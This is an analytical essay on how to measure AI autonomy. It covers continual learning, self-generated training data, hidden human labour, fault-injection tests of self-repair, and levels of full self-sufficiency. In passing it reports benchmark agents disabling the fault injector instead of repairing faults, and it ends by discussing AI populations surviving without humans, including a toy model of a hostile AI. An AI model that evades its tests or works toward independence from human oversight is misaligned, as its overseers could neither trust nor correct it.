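People would still have a lot to do. System M's rules would be fixed, much as evolution fixes some of an animal's instincts, and developers would find good rules by simulating lifetimes of learning and keeping the versions that did best. They would make only the simulated environments and the measure of success by hand. But each lifetime provides only one data point, so the search would need millions of lifetimes. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably decades away. They report no experiment with it, so the proposal identifies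 which jobs a system would have to take over from people but doesn't establish whether one can.

### The schooling objection

The case for lowering the score is that a system in long use has to learn because its surroundings change. If people do that learning for it, they are doing part of its work. Since the autonomy score measures how far a system operates without people, it should therefore be lower for this system than for one that learned for itself.

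One objection is that people also learn from selected material. A surgeon spends years learning from textbooks that editors compiled, exercises that teachers graded, and operations that senior colleagues chose for her to see first. Nobody says she operates less independently because of it. By the same reasoning, the coding agent's training shouldn't count against it.

One reply is that a pupil has some control over her education. Children learn more readily from people they have found reliable, and they ask for help when they realise they don't understand. Dupoux and colleagues treat this kind of learning from others as something System M could manage. They accept teaching but object that data scientists choose the trustworthy sources for a model, which leaves it unable to judge sources as it learns. This is a real difference, but it concerns how self-directed the learning was. A surgeon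 whose school allowed no questions is no less independent in the operating theatre than one whose school encouraged them.

The more promising reply is that the surgeon keeps learning after she qualifies. When a new instrument comes out, she reads about it, practises and changes her technique. Dupoux and colleagues say that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". If that is right, a model still needs people to teach it whenever there is something new to know.

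Given this reply, the human work an agent will still need is a better reason to lower its score than the work that went into training it. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of migrations on the day of release, and nobody retrains either of them for a year, during which several new database versions come out. One drops to 60 per cent. The other drops only to 88, because it works out the new versions by itself. The first needs people to prepare more data and the second hardly does, even if both took the same amount of human work to train. That earlier work explains how the agents became good, but anyone relying on them without human help has to worry about the work still to come.

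### Whether deployed systems go on learning

"Essentially nothing" is roughly true of a model, because its weights normally don't change after release, but it is less true of a system with a memory.

A model can already improve during a conversation. If a developer tells a coding agent that her company never deletes old tables, it can follow the rule for the rest of the session. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that such an improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's context, and tries to make it last by training on logged conversations. This is difficult because the rule about old tables could be wrong for another company, and some user remarks should not lead to any lasting change.

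Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback during deployment by storing memories. The coding agent could save a note about the tables and read it before the next migration. Whether it has then learned depends on what the evaluator has declared to be part of the system, because the model alone is the same as before, but the model and notes together can do something they couldn't do before. If the agent reads its notes before every task, users might not notice that the new knowledge is stored outside the model.

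Researchers are also working on changing a model's weights after release. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests whether a model trained on 20 facts, one at a time, can still use all the earlier ones after learning each new one. Each update may damage what the model learned from previous ones. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) removes the need for people to label the new data. Its method picks or constructs a few examples to represent everything seen so far, and on average it beat every competing method across five sets of texts. However, the task was sorting texts into categories, which is very different from keeping up with new database software.

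Models also fail to learn after release partly because companies choose to keep them frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model keep learning is "loss of certification", not computing time. Customers and auditors test one particular set of weights, and their reports may no longer hold once the weights change. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file. One of the eight steps in its argument is proved, six are supported by measurements and the last is still open. A company may therefore freeze a model for much the same reason that a developer insists on approving every edit. In that case, the model's need for retraining comes partly from how it is deployed, and an evaluator could test the same model with learning switched on.

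Dupoux and colleagues call this kind of work minor variations on a rigid system, compared with children who pick up a whole language. That comparison seems fair, but it doesn't justify treating all deployed systems alike, since an agent with a good memory may need people to retrain it much less often than one without.

### Curated data as a question about intelligence

If a model needed a million worked examples to learn what a person learns from ten, many people would see a lack of intelligence rather than a lack of autonomy. Chollet (2019) gives the best-known definition along these lines in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its *priors* (what it knew at the start), its *experience* (how much practice it had) and how different the new situations are from those it has met.

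Chollet wants to stop developers from "buying" skill. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge written in by hand, they can make a system as good as they like at a given task without making it any better at new ones. By his definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and have the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He offers this definition as a useful one, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that efficiency at gaining skill is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

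Chollet's definition of intelligence contradicts Chen and colleagues' comparison of two chess masters, who reach the same ability after ten years of practice and after one. For Chollet, the master who needed one year is more intelligent, other things being equal. On his definition, heavy use of curated data counts against intelligence, so the argument that it belongs only to the deployment fails for a second reason.

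The definition concerns how much experience a system needed, whoever gathered it, so it doesn't show that the data counts against autonomy. Suppose one model learns database migration from a thousand examples that engineers prepared, and another learns it equally well from a million attempts that it set up and checked by itself. The first is more efficient and so, with equal priors, more intelligent, but the second had more autonomy in its learning. A single figure for "data dependence" would mix up efficiency and autonomy.

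Chollet also distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces. A training procedure for neural networks is an intelligent system in his sense, and the frozen network it produces is a skill program. He warns that testing a skill program is not like giving a child a school test, because the child can adapt during the test. This also undermines the schooling objection, since the surgeon corresponds to the learner, whereas a model with frozen weights is closer to what the learner produced. An agent that takes notes and revises its methods falls somewhere in between.

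Dependence on curated data is still indirectly linked to autonomy. Chollet uses "flexibility" to mean handling a broad range of tasks, including ones the creators could not have foreseen, without further human intervention. A system that got its skill from a great deal of narrow data, and has little flexibility, will need people sooner when conditions change. The size of the original data set is a poor measure of this need, which an evaluator can test directly by withholding new data and seeing whether performance declines.

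### Training without human-written tasks

A model that wrote its own exercises and marked its own answers would take over several of the jobs people do in training models. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one that does this for programming puzzles.

A single language model plays two roles. As *proposer*, it writes a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program, which shows whether it works and what the right output is. As *solver*, the model then has to work out one missing piece: the output, an input that would give that output, or the program itself. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

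$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that the solver always or never gets right. Training therefore favours puzzles that are hard but solvable. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

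They tested the results on standard coding and mathematics problems, against models that had trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 curated examples. The comparison depends on the starting model:

| Starting model | Before | After self-made tasks | Best rival trained on curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding version | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general version | 39.8 | About 46.8 | 48.6 |
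| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

The figures are averages of the coding and mathematics scores, and the 46.8 is calculated from the separate gains that Zhao and colleagues report. Their main result is that 50.4 beats 48.6, the best score of any rival of that size, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When both started from the general version, or both from Llama, training on curated tasks gave slightly higher scores. Self-made exercises can clearly replace many human-written ones in this field, but they are not yet better in general.

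"Zero data" also describes only the last stage of training, in which people no longer set the exercises. The starting models had already learned from vast amounts of text and code that people wrote. People also designed the rewards and prompts, and wrote the interpreter that checks the answers.

Later systems have extended the method. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes R-Zero, in which a "Challenger" and a "Solver" develop from one model, and Agent0, which applies the idea to agents that use tools. But *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that such training often becomes unsustainable after early gains, partly because problems that look different keep exercising the same skill.

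Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, looked for the cause by training a model to predict the output of programs it had proposed itself. They varied the rewards and whether a filter kept out programs that crashed or gave different outputs when run twice. Before training, the model got about 14 per cent right. With the filter, it reached between 67 and 71 per cent, even when the model's only reward for its predictions was for giving the same answer repeatedly, right or wrong. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under all four combinations of rewards.

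So the puzzles still have to be filtered, but a program can do it. Someone had to write that program, but after that nobody has to read the puzzles. For an autonomy score, whether the filtering needs ongoing human work matters much more than whether the data was "curated".

Self-made training works for code because a computer can check a program. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) contrasts language with games, whose rules determine who has won. Nothing comparable certifies that a question in plain English is good. A test suite can check whether the coding agent's new database returns the right rows, but not whether the agent's summary for the customer is clear. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, find that research on self-made training is concentrated in fields where answers can be checked.

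They also give two signs that human material still helps. Models that invented requests without any examples covered the equivalent of at most 12 distinct kinds, while starting from a whole existing set of instructions raised this to 29. In a related method, where a model trains on answers it has labelled itself, a small mathematics model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds and a larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6, after which further rounds did little or made things worse. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a successor called SPICE that returns to existing documents, drawing its questions from passages it looks up. People wrote the passages, presumably for some other purpose, so they are human data but not curated data in the strict sense.

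### The people who prepare the data

Most commercial training still involves a lot of human work, some of it in poor conditions. Rani and Williams report on ILO surveys of data workers in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. Workers at outsourcing companies earned about $2.20 an hour in India and $1.10 in Kenya. More than half of those surveyed in India, and up to half in Kenya, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some content moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds, often involving violent material.

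Rani and Williams call autonomous AI a "convenient fiction". Their evidence shows convincingly that people do this work and that users seldom hear of it. It doesn't show how much any particular system depends on that work, because industry-wide figures on wages and working hours can't be converted into hours of work per model. The surveys also predate most of the self-made training described above.

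Nothing Rani and Williams propose requires a lower autonomy score either. They want companies to disclose where training data comes from and to let independent auditors inspect working conditions, similar to fair-trade labelling for coffee. Such a label would help a data worker in Nairobi more than deducting ten points from a model's autonomy score would. If the score did fall, a developer could raise it again by replacing her with software, which would not give her the recognition that Rani and Williams want for workers.

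Poor working conditions can affect autonomy indirectly. Workers under time pressure make more labelling errors, and a system trained on those errors can later fail and need a person to step in. An autonomy score would reflect those failures when they happened.

But Rani and Williams also include a different kind of work under the same heading, such as remotely assisting "autonomous" vehicles in real time. If a car would otherwise have stopped at a confusing junction, the operator's help is an intervention and should lower the score, even if the company hides it. The schooling objection doesn't apply to help given during the task. A surgeon taught by others can still operate alone, but not while a teacher is guiding her hands.

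### When people do the system's job

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a measure to expose this practice, which they call "Human-Instead-of-AI". The coefficient is the share of decisions that the AI makes alone:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{decisions made by the AI alone}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

A decision still counts as made by the system alone if a person only checks it afterwards or from time to time. Mairittha and colleagues say that a product with $\alpha$ below 0.5 shouldn't be sold as AI, and suggest a target of about 0.8 before release. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) offers a similar ratio for AI in chemistry, dividing the number of compulsory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions. That ratio rises with each added checkpoint, while $\alpha$ is meant to fall when a person does the work.

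In their one case study, an unnamed product marketed as AI had an $\alpha$ of 0.38, and human time made up over 90 per cent of the cost of its decisions. Its successor began at 0.45, reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering, and was then cleared for release.

The rise from 0.38 to 0.85 is less clear than it looks because the two numbers measure different things. The first is the share of decisions that the old product made alone in use. The second comes from a trial in which the new system and a person decided each case separately, and every disagreement counted as a case that needed a human. The system therefore got credit for autonomy when both made the same mistake, and lost credit when it was right and the person was wrong. Mairittha and colleagues acknowledge that a single case can't show how well the measure works elsewhere.

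The idea behind $\alpha$ is sound. It counts anyone who steps in, whether a customer or a contractor abroad, which closes a gap in scores that count only the user's involvement. But it leaves out the human work that goes into training, and a company can even raise its score by moving people into that work. Mairittha and colleagues list redefining labels among the jobs that people should do instead, and say that it directly increases future $\alpha$.

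A firm's software might read 1,000 invoices a month while clerks quietly handle 620 of them, so $\alpha$ is 0.38. The firm then moves the clerks to labelling old invoices, engineers retrain the software, and it handles 850 a month alone. If invoice formats never change, the firm no longer needs the clerks, and the gain in autonomy is real and lasting. If formats change constantly, the firm may need the same clerks to label new examples every month, in which case $\alpha$ will stay at 0.85 only while they keep labelling. The firm could show the difference by reporting the monthly hours of labelling beside $\alpha$, or by stopping the labelling for a few months and measuring how far $\alpha$ falls.

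## How to test self-diagnosis, resource management and recovery

An evaluator can also test how far a system depends on technicians by breaking something, keeping the technicians away and seeing whether the system recovers. Engineers call the deliberate breaking *fault injection*, and have long used it to find weak points in computer systems before real failures expose them.

### A test in five steps

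1. *Declare what belongs to the system.* The evaluator lists the model, software, machines and spare parts that count as the system. Everything else is outside help.
2. *List the faults.* The list should include shortages and hardware faults as well as software errors, and say what counts as recovery from each.
3. *Inject the faults.* The system gets no warning and no description of what is wrong.
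4. *Withhold human help for a set time.* If the system hasn't recovered after, say, an hour, the testers repair it themselves and move on to the next fault.
5. *Record what happened.* For each fault, the evaluator notes whether the system detected it, located it and repaired it, how long each took, and which component acted.

Testers must declare what belongs to the system before the test, because after a successful repair they may be tempted to count whatever made the repair as part of the system. For the hosted coding agent, the system might consist of the model, the autonomic manager, ten servers and two spares. The building, its electricity and the technicians would be outside the system.

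Testers should check that each fault can be repaired and doesn't clear up by itself. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repairs to business software, did this by running every task once with a known repair and once with no action.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) recommends injecting defects rather than symptoms. If a test tool just drops network packets, the only fix is to stop the tool, and the system has nothing of its own to repair. The paper also notes that in two earlier benchmarks, an agent could find the program causing the faults and disable it.

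Tests of resource management should use gradual shortages rather than sudden failures. Evaluators might fill a disk a little more each hour, or let a hosting budget run down. They should record how close each resource came to running out, since a system that runs out of disk space and then clears some has shown recovery but poor resource management.

Recording detection, location and repair separately is useful because a system could do well on the first two and still need a person for every repair. *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025) reviews research that divides the work in a similar way, and reports that AI mostly helps detect and interpret faults while human experts still decide what to do about them.

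A recovery test should also check that repairs last. After each repair, Fu and colleagues restarted the affected service or repeated the fault's trigger. In 782 of their 1,948 failed runs, the agent's change was in place when it declared the job finished but didn't survive this check.

### Four measures

The first measure is the share of faults that the declared system repairs without an intervention:

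$$R = \frac{F_{\text{self}}}{F}$$

Here $F$ is the number of faults injected and $F_{\text{self}}$ is the number that the system repaired within the time allowed.

The next two measures come from ordinary service with technicians on hand, because there are no interventions to count while they are away. If the system runs for $T$ hours, during which people make $I$ interventions and spend $H$ hours on maintenance of every kind, then

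$$\text{mean running time between interventions} = \frac{T}{I}$$

$$\text{maintenance hours per 1,000 running hours} = \frac{1000\,H}{T}$$

The fourth is survival time after support is withdrawn:

$$S = t_{\text{stop}} - t_{\text{withdrawal}}$$

where $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the moment of the first stoppage from which the system doesn't recover. This needs a separate and longer run, in which the testers repair nothing. If the system is still working when the run ends, the evaluator can only report that it survives for at least that long.

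Each measure detects something the others don't. A long time between interventions may only mean that little went wrong, whereas $R$ depends on faults that certainly occurred. But a system with many spare machines can have a high $R$ until the spares run out, and only the survival run would reveal this reliance on spares. Routine work, such as changing a battery before it fails, isn't an intervention, so it appears only in the maintenance hours.

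Pittman lists an earlier formula, by Meakin (2021), that also subtracts human help. It takes the number of changes in the state of the environment, subtracts the number of interactions with a supervisor, and divides the result by the number of changes. A coding agent that made 1,000 changes with 10 interactions would get 0.99. If it split each edit into ten smaller ones, it would get 0.999 with the same amount of help. Counting interventions per unit of running time avoids this problem.

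### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator tests the coding agent, its manager and its twelve servers with 20 faults. All the numbers here are made up.

| Fault | Injected | Detected | Located | Repaired without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program hangs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Disk fills up | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Disk starts to fail | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Update brings in a wrong setting | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
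| Only network switch dies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

So $R = 12/20$, or 60 per cent. The failing disks show why location and repair need separate columns. The system identified the disk as the cause only once but recovered twice, because moving the work to another server works whatever is wrong with the first one. The system diagnosed the dead switch perfectly but had no second switch to use.

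Over the previous quarter, the same system ran for 2,000 hours. Technicians intervened 8 times and spent 10 hours on maintenance, including 7 hours of routine work. The mean running time between interventions was $2000/8 = 250$ hours, and the maintenance rate was $1000 \times 10/2000 = 5$ hours per 1,000 running hours.

The evaluator then kept the technicians away from three identical copies. One stopped after 19 days and another after 31, while the third was still running when the test ended on day 40. The median survival time is 31 days. A mean would be misleading because nobody knows how long the third copy would have lasted.

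With only 20 faults, the 60 per cent is rough. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, and even that assumes that the faults are a fair sample of those the system will meet. Suppose that in real service 70 per cent of faults are hung programs, 10 per cent are full disks, 10 per cent are failing disks, 8 per cent are wrong settings and 2 per cent are dead switches. The expected share repaired is then

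$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.08 \times 0.25 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.845$$

The result has risen from 60 to 84.5 per cent with no change to the system. Either figure is defensible if the evaluator publishes the fault list with it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes the realistic option and draws its faults roughly in the proportions that an earlier study found in a large cloud service, where code bugs caused 27 per cent of serious incidents.

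### What AI agents can diagnose and repair

Several benchmarks already run parts of this test on AI agents. They come from site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services working.

Early results were poor. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests whether a model can find the causes of 335 failures from recorded logs, measurements and request traces. In January 2025 the best method got 11.34 per cent right. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4 per cent of the reliability scenarios. AIOpsLab, another 2025 benchmark, split each incident into separate tasks such as detection, location and repair, and counted a repair as successful if every service was up afterwards.

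Newer models do much better. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, an unofficial tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 per cent. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis on 59 recorded incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46. A model scores zero for an incident if it misses any of the true causes, and loses marks for each false one it adds.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) explains that OpenRCA supplies neither the time of the fault nor a stretch of data known to be healthy. This is part of what makes OpenRCA hard, because a method has to infer when the fault began. A system diagnosing itself would also have to work without this information.

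A system can guess the cause of a fault correctly, so *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses injected faults and labels each step by which they spread to the symptom that users notice. *DataTrace* (2026), which runs a similar test on data pipelines, reports that a large share of the correct answers in *OpenRCA 2.0* were ungrounded.

Recordings can test only diagnosis, because they contain nothing to repair. Clark and colleagues instead tested agents on live services with 90 problems, running each combination of agent and model three times per problem. Agents correctly diagnosed 38.1 to 72.6 per cent of the problems and repaired 40.4 to 78.5 per cent, depending on the combination and on whether unrelated disturbances were present. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired the fault 22 to 62 per cent of the time. Some did so by matching a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy,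 and others by trying fixes until one worked.

In one problem, which closely resembles the coding agent's dying disk, Clark and colleagues made a machine return occasional errors when programs read from its disk. Two of the agents, Stratus and Claude Code, blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the result may be weak evidence about today's best agents. It still shows why a fault list needs hardware faults, since an evaluator who broke only software would have had a much better impression of both agents.

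Fu and colleagues report the newest scores. Agents had an hour for each of 20 repair tasks in live applications, and twelve of the tasks involved more than one fault. To pass, an agent had to restore the service under continuing traffic, make a lasting repair, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3 per cent. Averaged over all reasoning settings, it passed 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent, but each model had only three attempts per task at each setting, so the gap could be due to chance.

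In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but 672 of these runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still draining. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, sometimes because it set a value correctly and then raised it too far.

Results are far worse when faults pile up. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, around 60 faults strike a live service in an hour, with about six active at once on average. Nobody tells the agent that anything is wrong. It wakes every two minutes to look at the alerts, and each fault lasts only 4 to 12 minutes before the testers remove it. The score is

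$$\frac{100\,(n_1 + n_2 + n_3)}{3F} \times \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $F$ is again the number of injected faults. The agent links an alert to the right incident for $n_1$ of them, goes on to locate the cause of $n_2$ of those, and repairs $n_3$ of the located ones in time. The penalty $d$ is 1 if the agent attempts anything forbidden and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden attempt halves the score.

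The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, but no method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults. An agent that located every fault and repaired none would score 66.7. On one of the applications, the top-scoring method completed all three stages for only 1 of 57 faults.

The difference between 64 per cent and 2.4 per cent comes partly from the number of faults, but Tian and colleagues also used cheaper models and allowed much less time. One of their agents handled 16.7 per cent of faults from start to finish when there were five in a run, 6.7 per cent when there were ten, and none in the full test. They caution that these runs also differed in other ways. Still, an evaluator who injects faults only one at a time will probably overestimate how well a system would cope with many at once.

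They also measured how much customer traffic suffered errors or delays in each run, and compared it with a run in which nobody acted. The best combination of method and model reduced this damage to 77.4 per cent of the no-action level, while the worst raised it to 150.5 per cent.

### Why repairing other machines is different

None of these results shows that an AI system can repair *itself*. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the agent worked from its own container beside the broken application and reached its model over the network. The container and the servers running the model were undamaged. An agent whose own system is faulty may be too impaired to notice the fault.

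A fault in an agent's own system can prevent the agent from repairing it. If the program that serves the model hangs, the model can't run to diagnose the problem. Other faults damage the evidence, such as a failing disk that holds the logs. Even if the agent knows what is wrong, it may have to restart the machine it runs on, and will then need notes or another program to finish the repair. It may also lack permission, since a company can give an agent full control of a customer's servers but no access to the servers the agent itself runs on.

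The fault list should cover the agent's own parts, including the serving program, the disk with its files, its memory and its connection to the model. Many systems will handle these faults by running two copies that monitor each other. This counts as self-repair if the evaluator has declared both copies part of the system. The test should then include faults that hit both copies at once, such as a bad update.

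A model that can't diagnose a failing disk in someone else's server is unlikely to do better with its own, so the benchmarks give some idea of whether a model has the knowledge for self-repair. They can't show whether it would be able to use that knowledge.

### Who made the repair

Suppose a server crashes and a scheduler, an ordinary program that assigns jobs to machines, restarts the coding agent on another server. The service has recovered without a person, but the model did nothing, and the service would have recovered equally well with a much worse model. This attribution problem affects any claim that a *model* can look after itself.

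Clark and colleagues report that a simple program that keeps restarting containers can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, a fixed set of rules without any language model came second with a score of 33.5. The best method scored 41.3, and it also relied on rules to group the alerts. The fixed rules had the highest repair share, at 2.4 per cent.

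Comparison runs can separate the model's contribution from the manager's. In the invented example, the evaluator would inject the same 20 faults in a second run, with the model still working on its database migration but cut off from the alerts and repair tools. A third run would switch off the manager and leave the repairs to the model. A fourth would switch off the manager and also cut the model off from the alerts and repair tools.

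| What could make repairs | Faults repaired, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Manager and model | 12 |
| Manager only | 10 |
| Model only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

The manager alone makes 10 of the 12 repairs. The model can make 3 by itself, but it adds only 2 to the total because the manager can also repair one of those faults. An evaluator who reported only the total of 12 might lead readers to think that the model was good at self-repair. The difference of 2 could also be luck, so in practice each run would need repeating several times.

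The table also shows how much the repair rate depends on the declared boundary. If the system is the model alone, it repairs 3 of the 20 faults, or 15 per cent. If the system also includes the manager, the figure is 60 per cent. An evaluator could include the technicians as well and claim 100 per cent, but their 8 repairs would still be interventions.

The right boundary depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a service to run in a remote place wants the result for the model and manager together, since it doesn't matter to them which one restarts the server. Someone comparing two models needs to know what difference each model makes when paired with the same manager.

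An agent's software can also contain human work. *Diviner* (2026) describes a diagnosis agent for large computing infrastructure that, after several rounds of refinement, traced one class of incident to its source within minutes. Experts had written the agent's checks, refined them after each incident, and still validated its findings. The checks are like curated data because people did the work beforehand, while the validation is human help during the incident. An evaluator could run the agent without the checks to find out how much they contribute.

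Comparing a system's scores before and after removing several resources at once shows only their combined effect. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* makes this point about a knowledge base that combined diagnostic steps, conditions and descriptions of tools. If the score falls without the knowledge base, the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

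### Failures in large training runs

Training a large model ties up thousands of processors for weeks, so failures are common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run needed significant manual intervention only three times, and automation handled the other interruptions.

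This comes to one unexpected interruption about every 3 hours, but only one significant manual intervention every 18 days. By that count, the run recovered by itself from over 99 per cent of its unexpected interruptions. This probably overstates $R$, because "significant" excludes smaller interventions. The count would also exclude technicians who replaced broken processors without delaying the run, although their hours would belong in the maintenance rate.

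Llama 3 contributed nothing to these recoveries, since it was the model being trained, and the software around it would have restarted any other model in the same way. A high value for the training system is therefore no evidence of how well the finished model could maintain itself.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 graphics processors spent 97 per cent of its time on productive training, compared with the more than 90 per cent that Meta reported earlier. ByteDance's software prioritises removing suspect machines quickly over identifying their exact faults. This is sensible when every minute of delay idles thousands of processors, but it means that the system recovers well partly by postponing diagnosis. The 97 per cent also measures lost time rather than human work, so it can't replace the count of interventions.

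### Machines that nobody can reach

Sealed machines provide a natural version of the survival test. In 2018 Microsoft filled a container of 864 servers with dry nitrogen and lowered it to the sea floor off Orkney. After raising it two years later, Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. It suspected that the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into the equipment had helped.

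This shows that a data centre can run for two years without repairs, but provides little evidence about self-repair. Servers that failed stayed broken, and the data centre kept running because the rest didn't fail. The container also took its electricity through a cable from the shore, so it depended on infrastructure as much as any other data centre.

Orbit is a harder case, because radiation causes extra errors and the machine can't be hauled up at the end. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent ordinary servers to the International Space Station in 2017, protected by software instead of heavy shielding, but astronauts were on hand if something went wrong. A satellite that the start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 carries a powerful Nvidia processor and has no crew. If it keeps working for years, that will again show how long it survived, but only a record of its faults could show whether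 it repaired anything.

NASA came much closer to the five-step test in 1999, when its Remote Agent software took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Engineers simulated several faults, including a thruster that wouldn't fire. The software detected the problem and switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster. It also ran into a real fault that wasn't among the spacecraft faults the engineers had listed. A timing error in its own code stopped it from issuing commands, and it needed help from the ground.

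A spacecraft engineering standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11, also grades the ability to keep running separately from the ability to carry out the mission. Published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, it has four levels for mission execution (E1 to E4), two for failure management (F1 and F2) and two for managing mission data.

| Level | What the spacecraft does by itself |
|---|---|
| E1 | Carries out the mission under control from the ground, apart from a few safety functions |
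| E2 | Carries out operations that people on the ground planned in advance |
| E3 | Adapts its operations to events |
| E4 | Works towards goals that people have set |
| F1 | Detects a failure, isolates the faulty part, puts itself in a safe state and reports to the ground |
| F2 | Does all this, then returns to normal operation and resumes the mission |

A spacecraft can combine the levels in different ways. One at E2 and F2 follows a fixed plan and returns to it by itself after a failure. Another at E4 and F1 chooses its own steps towards a goal but waits in a safe state for instructions after a failure. The coding agent, working from a goal for hours, looks much like E4. If the software around it only raised an alarm when a disk failed and let it crash, the agent wouldn't even reach F1.

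The two failure levels correspond to stages of the test. F1 requires a system to detect a fault, locate it and respond well enough to prevent further damage, and F2 also requires it to recover. But two levels are too few to compare systems that each repair some faults and not others. The system in the invented example would reach F2 for hung programs, but with the dead switch it only found the fault.

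## What complete independence from people would require

Microsoft's sealed underwater data centre ran for two years without a repair, but it used electricity from the shore and chips that people had made. Even a system that repaired 20 out of 20 injected faults would eventually run out of spare parts. A test of a single building therefore cannot show that a system belongs at the top of a self-sufficiency scale. Two recent definitions offer a possible top level, both based on what an AI could do if there were no people left.

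### If everyone disappeared

According to Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defines AGI as an AI that could continue civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had moved into a robot body. Buterin admits that this would be very hard to measure. He thinks it captures the difference many people sense between AGI and the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly relies on human input.

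*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar milestone in much more detail. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", which means a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can maintain the industry. If every human died, the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

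The first job on her list is staying switched on. Robots would have to repair, and eventually replace, the equipment that powers the chips and the buildings that house them. The AIs could at first fit more copies of themselves on the same machines by compressing themselves into smaller models or writing more efficient code. Once those savings ran out, they would need more hardware, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and putting up new buildings and power plants. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

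Cotra's definition requires an AI population to grow, which goes beyond self-sufficiency. A village that feeds itself doesn't become dependent when its population stops growing. Similarly, an AI population that replaced every worn-out chip but never added one would not need people, yet it would fail Cotra's definition. The top of an autonomy scale could reasonably require only that the AI population replace whatever wears out.

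An online toy model, *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, expresses that standard as an equation. The model explores whether a hostile AI would destroy the industry it runs on before it had built its own:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r_M\,C\,S\,(1 - M) - \delta_M M$$

Here $M$ is the capacity of industry that machines run alone, $C$ is the amount of working computing power, and $S$ is the industrial support available. $r_M$ is how fast machines can build new capacity, and $\delta_M$ is how fast capacity wears out. Machine industry shrinks unless the first term, for building, is at least as large as the second, for wear. The model's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how near the real world is to that point.

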